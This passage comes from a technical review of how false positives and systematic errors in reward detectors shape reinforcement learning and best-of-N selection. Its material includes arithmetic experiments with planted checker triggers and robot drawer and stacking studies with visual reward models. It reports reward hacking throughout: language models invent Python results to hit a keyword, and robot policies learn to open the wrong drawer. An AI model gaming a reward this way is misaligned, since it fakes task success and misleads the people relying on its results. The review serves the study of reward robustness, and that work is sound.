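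Under strong training, an outcome's highest scores matter more than its mean score, because the weight exp(r/β) grows so quickly with r that a few extreme episodes can dominate the average weight. Suppose every success scores 0.8, while 90% of look-alikes score 0.3 and the other 10% score 1.0, so that look-alikes average only 0.37. The ratio of look-alikes to successes falls to 0.67 times its initial value at β = 1 and to 0.35 times at β = 0.2. At β = 0.05 it rises to 5.5 times its initial value, because the few look-alikes that score 1.0 now dominate the average. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible. Someone who tested the reward with a short, cautious training run would have seen look-alikes becoming rarer relative to successes.

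### Picking the best of N attempts

The simplest way to optimise against a detector is best-of-N selection, which requires no training. The initial policy makes N attempts, the detector scores each one, and the attempt with the highest score is kept. A larger N applies more optimisation pressure. The method is common with language models, and researchers can work out its effects exactly because the policy never changes.

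If the detector answers yes or no, best-of-N keeps one of the accepted attempts at random. Iyengar shows that the probability of ending up with a success is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ],

where a is the probability that an attempt succeeds and the detector accepts it, and s is the probability that the detector accepts it at all. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the N attempts passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the detector's precision, and no number of attempts can raise it.

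For the policy that succeeds 1% of the time, ten attempts yield a success 8.7% of the time. A detector that accepted the same successes and no failures would raise this to 9.1%, so the false positives barely matter. They matter more as attempts increase: the success rate is 42% with false positives and 62% without them at 100 attempts, and 49% and 100% with unlimited attempts. Iyengar proves that the average loss from false positives is at most N × f, which explains why tests with few attempts look reassuring.

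Running the detector again or adding more detectors often doesn't help. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the precision ceiling whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

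Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling for language models that write programs, using the benchmarks' original tests as the verifier and much larger test sets as the ground truth. They drew at least 200 programs per task on one benchmark and 50 on the other. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. When they assumed that a wrong program does harm, as a hidden bug would, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation. For some weak models it was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all.

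The optimum is this low because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks produce an accepted answer within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a larger share of accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a policy has the success rate of the 20% policy above on half of the tasks and that of the 1% policy on the other half. With one attempt per task, 9% of accepted answers are wrong, since nearly all of them come from the easy tasks. With unlimited attempts, every task ends with an accepted answer and 28% of those answers are wrong, even though the false share within each kind of task stays the same.

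Training on several tasks at once can also raise the overall false share under a yes-or-no reward, because the ideal formula applies to each instruction separately. A rising overall share therefore does not prove that the policy has found a better trick on any one task.

When the detector returns graded scores, best-of-N depends on ever smaller parts of the score range. The ROC curve shows this well. It plots the share of successes that a detector accepts against the share of failures it accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for very large N, accuracy usually depends on just two things: how often the initial policy succeeds, which we can call q, and the slope m of the curve at its strict end, where the false-positive rate is close to zero. The limit is

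mq / (mq + 1 − q).

The slope m is how many times more likely a success is than a failure to get one of the very highest scores. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time, m has to be 36 for the final choice to be right 90% of the time. If it succeeds 1% of the time, m has to be 891. But if the detector gives some successes a score that no failure ever reaches, accuracy rises to 100%.

For a given success rate, AUROC determines how well a detector chooses between two attempts. Dorner and colleagues show that if each attempt succeeds with probability q, the higher-scoring of two attempts is a success with probability exactly q² + 2q(1 − q) × AUROC. With q = 20% and an AUROC of 0.9, this raises the success rate from 20% to 33%. Choosing among a thousand attempts is a much harder test, and AUROC is almost no guide to it, because AUROC averages over the whole ROC curve while the outcome here depends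 on only one end of it.

Youden's index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is no better a guide on its own. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how far a system that keeps the first accepted answer falls short of the best possible one. The shortfall depends on both the index and the ratio between the initial policy's success rate and the rate at which the verifier accepts its answers. In the first example, the index is 0.94 for both policies, but with no limit on the number of attempts, the formula gives a shortfall of 4.5 percentage points for the stronger policy and 51 for the weaker one.

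Dorner and colleagues prove that results from a moderate amount of selection can't, in general, be extrapolated to more. For almost any detector whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of attempts tested so far, two other detectors would have given practically the same results up to that point. With further attempts, the accuracy of one goes to 100% and that of the other to zero. The fall to zero requires a ROC curve that isn't concave, with failures getting the very highest scores. If the curve is concave, meaning that stricter thresholds never make accepted answers less reliable, more attempts can't lower accuracy. Even then, the early results don't show whether accuracy will keep improving or has already stopped.

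Dorner and colleagues saw this with real models. They had a small language model answer a school mathematics question 1,000 times and used several larger and smaller models as verifiers to score the answers. All the verifiers led to almost the same accuracy when choosing from up to three attempts, but their accuracy differed more when they had more attempts to choose from.

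## Which detector errors does a policy learn to exploit?

Suppose two detectors each accept 10% of a policy's failures. The first accepts them at random, while the second accepts exactly those in which the gripper hides the drawer. The policy can get more reward from the first detector only by opening the drawer more often, but it can also get more from the second by hiding the drawer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt succeeded, and systematic if it also depends on some feature of the task or the attempt. The rate of random errors stays constant during training, but the rate of systematic errors can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

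### Random errors mostly slow learning

As the previous section explained, random errors narrow the gap in average reward between success and failure. The size of that gap is Youden's index, usually written as

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

The drawer detector, which accepted 10% of failures and rejected 20% of successes, has a J of 0.7. A perfect detector has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. Training compares each attempt with the average, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J.

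Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO, which divides each reward's distance from the group average by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the share of attempts that fail and η is the step size, then in the simplest case p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Failures become rarer when J is positive and more common when J is negative. To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 programming problems and randomly flipped the test suites' verdicts at fixed rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of validation problems.

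| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Rad and colleagues argue that random errors with a positive J change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. Their runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they support the claim about speed better than the claim about the endpoint. The theory also assumes no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, training settles where the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, and a smaller J leaves the final policy closer to the initial one.

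False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, which the formula may explain. When few attempts succeed, a detector that accepts 70% of failures produces rewards that vary a lot, so σ is large. At a success rate of 12.8%, J/σ is about 0.7 with false positives alone and 1.6 with false negatives alone. Once more than half of the attempts succeed, false negatives give the lower J/σ, so false positives slow learning most for a policy that still fails most of the time.

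### Adding systematic errors to an exact checker

Egashira and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could add one error at a time and track its effect. Training ran for 500 steps, each using 64 new problems with four answers to each. The next table gives pass@1, the share of problems a model gets right in one attempt, on 500 fresh problems.

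| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
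| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends up near the level reached with the exact checker. If the number of steps is fixed, a noticeable gap can remain, as with OLMo's 80.0%. In a plateau, accuracy improves and then stalls well below the exact checker's level, and in a collapse it falls.

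The near-miss error quickly produced a plateau. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, as the models learned to give roughly right answers. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so once the checker accepted all four answers to a problem, the model could learn nothing more from them. The random-error theory can describe this stall after the fact, since a false-positive rate near 100% brings J down to about zero, but J measured before training would not have predicted it.

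The theory explains the collapse less well. A checker that accepts every right answer has no false negatives, so its J cannot fall below zero, and random errors with a J of zero or more never make a policy worse. Yet rewarding the word "python" cut Qwen's pass@1 from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model began writing Python code, which it could not run, followed by an invented result. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one response gave about −33.05. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and then did the arithmetic correctly.

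A checker with a lower error rate can even do more harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the near-miss range so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer errors at the start of training, but both models, especially OLMo, ended up worse than with the full range. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

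Systematic false negatives did much less damage because the models could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so it rejected nearly all right answers at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the program that identified the language, and both then improved at arithmetic. But if a detector rejects every success on a type of task, the policy can't avoid the false negatives and learns nothing from that type of task.

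### Which triggers spread

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two keywords with what they call conditional advantage. They use the exact checker to calculate the advantage of each answer in a sample (the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation). The conditional advantage of a phrase is the average advantage of the answers containing it. It is positive if answers with the phrase are right more often than the others.

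The test of this idea used 51 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5 to 15% of OLMo's initial answers. One model was trained for each phrase, with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Accepted phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
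| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear as the model learned correct arithmetic. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. They spread even when rare, because they appeared alongside correct answers.

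Initial frequency may matter because, as the previous section described, training tends to favour the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours, and right answers are already more common than a rare trigger. An instruction-tuned model in the same study never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most versions of the near-miss error, perhaps because it could already get close to the right answer. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the detector.

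Whether a policy learns to exploit an error also depends on how reliably the error occurs. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the error, and training was only slightly slower than with the exact checker. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and Qwen got worse for about 100 steps before it began to recover. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 survey of 58 studies, attributes the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage. But Egashira and colleagues calculate that quantity with the exact checker, so it doesn't depend on how often the error occurs. The rule about mean rewards from the previous section explains the result better. A wrong answer that is rewarded half the time has a mean reward of 0.5, so it can become more common only while the policy's mean reward is below 0.5. When the error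 occurs every time, a wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one, so its mean reward never falls below the policy's.

Some errors are hard for a policy to trigger. When the checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the error only delayed training. The exception was a range around 300, close to the length that answers reached anyway under the exact checker.

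Using the exact checker on every tenth step was enough to delay training that would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing the collapse required the exact checker on every second step. Even then, the false-positive rate usually still rose to 100%, because the models learned to produce the trigger alongside correct reasoning. A policy can therefore succeed most of the time despite a high false-positive rate during training.

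The main patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters. But all of these experiments used one kind of arithmetic and errors that the researchers designed.

### How much error is tolerable?

Published estimates of how much error training can tolerate seem to contradict each other. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. According to the survey, their main model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. A Llama model collapsed with rewards reversed on only 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

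Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that even random errors do more or less harm depending on how they are grouped. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs, and sometimes reversed the test results for every program in a group. At rates up to 20%, average accuracy late in training stayed within one percentage point of the error-free level, though the confidence intervals are wide enough to include losses of several points. Reversing the results of individual programs did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864.

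For example, if all eight programs in a group fail, reversing every verdict gives them all the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Reversing only one verdict gives that program an advantage of about 2.6, and GRPO strongly reinforces it.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion after training a model on mathematics problems whose answer keys contained wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Accuracy ended 8 to 10 percentage points lower than with correct keys when every key was wrong, and 1.5 points lower when a tenth were wrong. They also rechecked the data behind an earlier report that models could learn from entirely wrong answers, and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

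These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the errors tended to cancel out. A wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time, and here the model already tended to make that mistake. Correction methods that assume random errors didn't help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates.

*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the outcome depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. For example, some language-model judges accept empty answers or fixed phrases with no content, and policies have learned to produce them. Chance also plays a part, since in one study that the survey covers, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs against the same judge collapsed. In another, researchers built eight biases into judges, and policies exploited six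 of them after 68 to 478 steps.

The survey also leaves several disagreements open, including why a Qwen model's mathematics score rose by 21 points when its rewards were random, which J alone can't explain. The benchmark may have been in the model's training data, or the training algorithm may have amplified the model's existing behaviors. The cause matters for the whole literature because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

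### False positives in rewards from images

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had raised the same concern about visual rewards. It studied models such as CLIP, which turn images and text into lists of numbers. The reward is the similarity between the list for the agent's behaviour and the list for the instruction. One such detector, Pixl2R, classified about 90% of held-out examples correctly in three games. But agents trained with its reward added to the games' own scored lower than agents trained without a detector, with 12.4 against 24.9 in one game and 9.4 against 16.8 in another.

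The detectors also gave high scores to videos played backwards and to instructions with "do not" added. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game where the agent must fetch a key and leave through a door, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

To isolate the effect of false positives, Huang and colleagues replaced the detector with a program that read the game's internal state. All the agents in this comparison also received a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

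| Reward for following instructions | Reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Correct | 100%, and sooner |
| Small rewards for getting near each subgoal | 73% |
| Rewards for subgoals in any order | 17% |

When the order of subgoals didn't matter, agents went straight to the door, the last subgoal, without the key. Huang and colleagues count every success in the run with no instruction reward as a false negative, and conclude that false positives are worse. But this comparison depends on the curiosity bonus. Without it, agents that got no instruction reward never reached the exit, so a detector that misses every success can also prevent learning when the policy has no other guidance.

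As a remedy, they gave a single yes-or-no reward once the similarity passed a strict threshold. This raised Pixl2R's score in the first game from 12.4 to 31.2, but did not help in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They also tried reducing the reward for any instruction that the detector accepted often. That helped in two games but hurt in the third, where an agent has to repeat tasks such as drinking water to survive.

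Later detectors mostly use VLMs that generate text, but false positives remain a problem. The 0.8 threshold in *VLAW* follows the same logic as Huang and colleagues' remedy, though the comparison supporting that threshold used only 40 hand-labelled episodes. Lee and colleagues also show the opposite error, in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

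### From text to cameras

The arithmetic of J applies to any yes-or-no reward with random errors, whether the detector takes text or images as input. GRPO also stops learning from a task once every attempt at it earns the same reward.

There is direct evidence that visual detectors make systematic errors. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that errors in VLM feedback on simulated robots resemble noise that depends on features of the behaviour, a kind that existing filtering methods struggle to detect. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the VLM judge erred almost every time a cube was held below the tray's rim, and the damaging keyword errors were similarly consistent. Luo and colleagues have since shown that a robot policy can learn to exploit such an error during training when the failure looks like progress on the task.

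Tests that add random errors to a robot's detector may be too reassuring. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes such a test on a system that uses a success detector to decide when to move on to the next command. Random errors at a rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false positives hurt performance badly because the system moved on too early, while false negatives had only a moderate effect. The paper warns that false negatives may have done less harm because the next check usually corrected a random one, whereas a real detector might repeat the mistake for a long time.

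The keyword experiments are only an analogy for robot behavior. A language model can write any word in any answer, but a robot has to move itself or an object to change what the camera sees, and its initial policy may rarely reach a position that triggers the detector's error. Small changes in lighting or pose could also make a visual error unreliable. In the arithmetic experiments, some errors were harmless because they were rare, and others because they were unreliable, but those results don't show how rare or unreliable a visual error would have to be to be harmless.

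The speed of exploitation doesn't carry over to robots either. Fifty steps of the arithmetic training involved 12,800 answers, far more than the episodes in a short run on a real robot, though a simulated run can reach that many. The kinds of failure may still correspond loosely. A half-inserted peg is like a near-miss answer, because a policy that learns to produce it has learned part of the task, so a plateau seems more likely. Opening the wrong drawer is closer to the "python" case, because a robot that opens the wrong drawer usually leaves the right one shut.

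## What happened when robot policies were trained against visual reward models?

Exploitation is easiest to notice when the reward rises but the robot never completes the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on a nut-assembly task with a VLM judge's verdicts as the only reward. Across five runs, the reward rose but the arm never completed the task.

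The judge, an off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL model, tended to report success too early, for example when the gripper had only picked the object up. To measure this on another task, moving a can, the researchers took three demonstrations and cut each one off at every possible moment. The judge accepted all the clips in which the can was already in place, but also 26% of those in which it wasn't. A second vision-language model then repeatedly rewrote the judge's instruction. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it reduced the judge's errors on the clips, counting false positives a hundred times as heavily as missed successes. The best version produced no false positives on the clips but rejected 31% of the successes.

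Policies did better with the rewritten instructions, both in simulation and on a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes on the arm, the success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as in control runs with a hand-written success criterion. On the can task, a judge that missed almost a third of the successes was a better reward than one that accepted a quarter of the unfinished attempts. But Gumbsch and colleagues counted false positives only on demonstrations, in which the robot is always on its way to succeeding, so their results don't show how often either version of the judge accepted failures during training.

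### A bowl in a dish rack

Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, did count false positives while a physical robot was learning. The robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. Its policy, the general-purpose model π₀, succeeded in 20% of trials. The researchers left π₀ unchanged and trained a small second policy to choose the random noise that π₀ turns into movements, since some noise leads to better movements.

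The robot lost one point at every step and regained up to one point from the reward model's score. The episode ended as soon as the reward model detected success, which meant a success probability above 0.6 for Robometer and a grade of 5 out of 5 for RoboReward-4B, a smaller version of the grading model from Lee and colleagues. Training lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes.

| Reward model | True positives in training | False positives in training | Success rate afterwards |
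|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

In 88% of the episodes that RoboReward scored as successes, the robot had failed. RoboReward often gave a 5 when the robot moved something other than the bowl. Each of these mistakes rewarded the wrong movement and ended the episode before the robot could go on to the bowl.

RoboReward did worse on a two-stage task, in which the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. π₀ tended to drop the corn next to the pot, and RoboReward often scored that 5 out of 5, so the robot moved on to the lid. After training, the robot still dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack. Its success rate stayed at 20%, compared with 70% after training with Robometer.

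It is surprising that the bowl policy improved at all with RoboReward. If the policy had learned only from a yes-or-no verdict, the formula for ideal training would suggest a final success rate close to the detector's precision, about 12% here. Perhaps the grades at each step also rewarded real progress. The false positives may also have been spread over several objects, so training did not reinforce any one mistake very often.

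The experiment had no control run with ground truth as the reward, so we can't tell how much better the robot would have done with a perfect detector. Liang and colleagues don't say how many failures RoboReward correctly rejected, so we can't calculate its false-positive rate. They also give only totals for the whole of training, so we can't see whether that rate grew. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, and a gap as large as the one between 11 and 17 successes would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

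### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer had a clean record with the bowl, but not with a cabinet of drawers. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues published the most detailed test so far of what a policy learns from a visual reward model. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An episode counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. A program assigned these labels from the drawers' positions in the simulator, which the reward models did not have access to.

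The policy was a diffusion policy, which refines random noise step by step into a short sequence of movements. Luo and colleagues had trained it on demonstrations, without any learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

They then trained all 252 million parameters of its denoising network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each run had 40 iterations of 126 episodes, 5,040 in total. After each episode, a frozen reward model scored eight frames from 0 to 1. For Robometer, the score was the probability of success at the last frame, and for RoboReward-8B it was the expected grade, rescaled. In the control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, as a fraction of 54 mm. The researchers tested every policy on the same 512 random seeds to keep conditions the same.

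The table gives the changes from the initial policy in percentage points. One set of runs used the reward from the bowl experiment, including its per-step penalty and automatic success test.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with the bowl experiment's reward | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
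| Ground truth (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals extend 3 to 5 points either way, so the control runs' 1.6-point change is indistinguishable from zero. Luo and colleagues later repeated the Robometer and control runs three more times each. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in all eight Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in the eight control runs. Only the reward differed between the two sets of runs, so it must have caused the gap.

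After training with Robometer, the policy opened the correct drawer in about 27% of episodes and only the wrong one in about 25%. In about half of the successes gained during training across the eight runs, the arm opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one out by more than 20 mm. Successes without that side effect rose by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 10.8 in the control runs.

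Luo and colleagues also trained a second initial policy, on a different drawer layout, and compared each seed's episode before and after training. Across five runs with Robometer, 302 episodes changed from failures other than wrong-object failures to successes, and 189 changed from such failures to wrong-object failures. Changes between successes and wrong-object failures nearly cancelled out, with 45 episodes changing in one direction and 50 in the other. The policy got better at pulling drawers open but not at choosing the right one.

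The evidence from this second policy is harder to interpret, because earlier training had already exposed it to both reward models, and its wrong-object failures rose by only 3.8 points. The researchers also used this policy to test a simple classifier as the reward. They trained the classifier on camera features from 384 labelled episodes of the drawer task, three quarters of them from policies in earlier training experiments. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. The small classifier, whose training data included this robot's own failures, was a better reward than a general model trained on a million recordings.

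### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues tested whether the behavior would also occur outside the simulator. They built a real cabinet with the same dimensions as the simulated one and ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training. They tested the initial policy, three policies from the Robometer runs and three from the control runs. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

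| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with ground truth (control) | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The three policies trained with Robometer failed by opening the wrong drawer in 29 of their 120 trials and succeeded in 21. Each failed this way in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for each control policy. The researchers had decided before the first trial to compare the two rewards on this failure. Its rate was 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the control reward, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

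The hardware trials confirm that the failure became more frequent, but not that success did, because the rise in success from 10.8% to 17.5% is small enough to be chance. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials show that a habit learned from simulated images can persist on a real robot. They do not show whether training on real camera images would produce the same habit.

### How an AUROC of 0.85 hid the problem

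Before training a policy on a reward model, a careful team would check that the model can tell successes from failures. During training, the team would check that success is rising. In the simulated drawer experiment, both checks gave good results.

On the initial policy's 512 episodes, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 for successes against all failures. For successes against wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539, hardly better than guessing. Both figures can be true because AUROC is an average over pairs of one success and one failure. The 512 episodes contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Of the 424 failures, 17% were wrong-object failures, so they appeared in 17% of the pairs. If λ stands for that share, the overall figure splits exactly into two parts:

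AUROC = λ × AUROC(wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other failures)

0.850 = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914

The other failures were mostly attempts that made little progress, and Robometer rejected them easily. They made up 83% of the failures, so they largely determined the overall AUROC. It would have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had scored them all below every success. The actual AUROC of 0.85 is therefore weak evidence of how well Robometer rejected wrong-object failures, the one kind that training was about to make more common.

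The masking was more extreme with the second initial policy. Luo and colleagues pooled 20,992 episodes from that policy and the policies they trained from it. The overall AUROC was 0.813, but against wrong-object failures it was 0.372, so Robometer usually scored the wrong drawer above the right one. Of the 16 highest-scoring episodes, 13 were wrong-object failures.

To find out what Robometer's scores depended on, the researchers had it score the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, nearly all the scores fell to about 0.01, so the type of task did affect them. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, videos of the middle drawer opening still scored higher on average (0.75) than videos of the top drawer opening (0.60). RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin.

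Robometer's developers had tried to prevent this kind of error by training it on videos paired with instructions for other tasks. In their own tests, it picked the video that matched the instruction in 97.6% of comparisons. Two drawers in one cabinet are probably a harder case, because the right and wrong videos differ only in which drawer moves. Luo and colleagues suggest adding training examples in which a robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

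### A success test that prefers the wrong drawer

In the bowl experiment, Robometer's 0.6 threshold also determined when an episode ended. Luo and colleagues applied the same threshold to 4,464 drawer episodes. It accepted 89% of wrong-object failures, 73% of successes and 2% of other failures.

The test also accepted the wrong-object failures sooner, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. The reward from the bowl experiment subtracts a point for every step until the test detects success. An arm that opens the wrong drawer therefore stops losing points about 60 steps earlier than one that opens the right drawer, and can receive a higher total reward.

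If these rates also held for the policies in the main drawer experiment, the detector's false-positive rate would have risen from roughly 17% for the initial policy to roughly 32% after training with Robometer, because wrong-object failures went from a sixth of all failures to a third. The share of accepted episodes that were failures would hardly have changed, going from 52% to 53%, which is close to what the formula for ideal training predicts for a yes-or-no reward.

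### When success falls instead

Successes and wrong-object failures both became more common, as the first-order rule predicts when both score above the average episode. Robometer's mean score on the initial policy's episodes was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall.

Training raised the overall mean score to about 0.46. If wrong-object failures still scored about 0.61 by then, more training would have made them even more common. Stopping earlier would not have avoided the problem either. In the runs from the second initial policy, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 iterations, successes and wrong-object failures were both more common than at the start. Fewer iterations would have produced fewer wrong-object failures but also fewer successes.

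The outcome is different when the failure gets the highest scores and training is strong enough to find them. Luo and colleagues observed this in a more restricted form of training. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to turn into movements. A selector can learn to choose almost only the few sequences with the highest scores.

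They used this method on the drawer task and on a stacking task, in which the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The stacking runs in the table used a blue decoy and LIV, a model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. The percentages pool five drawer runs and four stacking runs.

| | Before training | Learned reward | Ground truth (control) |
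|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer: success | 19% | 7% | 77% |
| Drawer, Robometer: wrong-object failures | 18% | 83% | 4% |
| Stacking, LIV: success | 32% | 6% | 88% |
| Stacking, LIV: wrong-object failures | 28% | 69% | 7% |

In both tasks, policies trained on the learned reward mostly acted on the wrong object. True success fell sharply, so anyone measuring it would have noticed. This is the familiar form of exploitation, in which performance falls as the reward rises.

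The drawer selectors used a frozen copy of the network that served as the second initial policy in the full training runs, and both were trained against the same reward model, Robometer. The main difference was how far training raised Robometer's mean score, which rose by 0.06 in the full training runs and by 0.31 to 0.49 in the selector runs. So a reward model can appear safe under mild training, with success going up, and then do serious damage when a stronger method raises its score further.

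Exploitation was common but not universal in the selector experiments. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 that Luo and colleagues ran with learned rewards, including all five drawer runs with Robometer but none of the six with LIV. In the stacking task, LIV led the policy to the decoy when the decoy was blue but not when it was nearly the same red as the target. The pattern was reversed with Robometer, with increases in two of five runs for the near-red decoy and none for the blue one. A policy may therefore exploit a reward model in one scene but not in another that differs only in the colour of a cube.

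### How far the drawer results reach

The full training runs cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward. In stacking, training against Robometer raised wrong-object failures from 20% to 69% in one of three cube arrangements and eliminated them in the other two. The hardware trials cover only the drawer task, with three trained policies per reward.

The drawer scene also made this failure easy to learn. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the initial policy pulled it further out without completing the task in about one episode in seven. The researchers had also picked a layout in which the initial policy sometimes succeeded but usually failed, which left many low-scoring attempts for training to replace. The effect would probably have been smaller if the initial policy had rarely touched the wrong drawer or had already succeeded most of the time. The experiments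 show that a wrong-object failure can become more common while the success rate rises, but not how often this happens in ordinary robot training.

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the drawer experiments or a reply to them. The bowl experiment provides some independent support, since RoboReward also rewarded a real robot there for moving the wrong object. But Liang and colleagues did not report how often the trained robot still made that mistake, so only Luo and colleagues provide evidence that the failure can become more frequent as the success rate rises.

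## Does higher offline accuracy lead to better trained policies?

An AUROC of 0.85 did not reveal the wrong-drawer habit, but that was one reward model on one task. In several robot experiments that compared detectors, the one with the best offline score also trained the best policy. These were mostly experiments where the detectors differed a lot in quality.

### Experiments in which the better detector won

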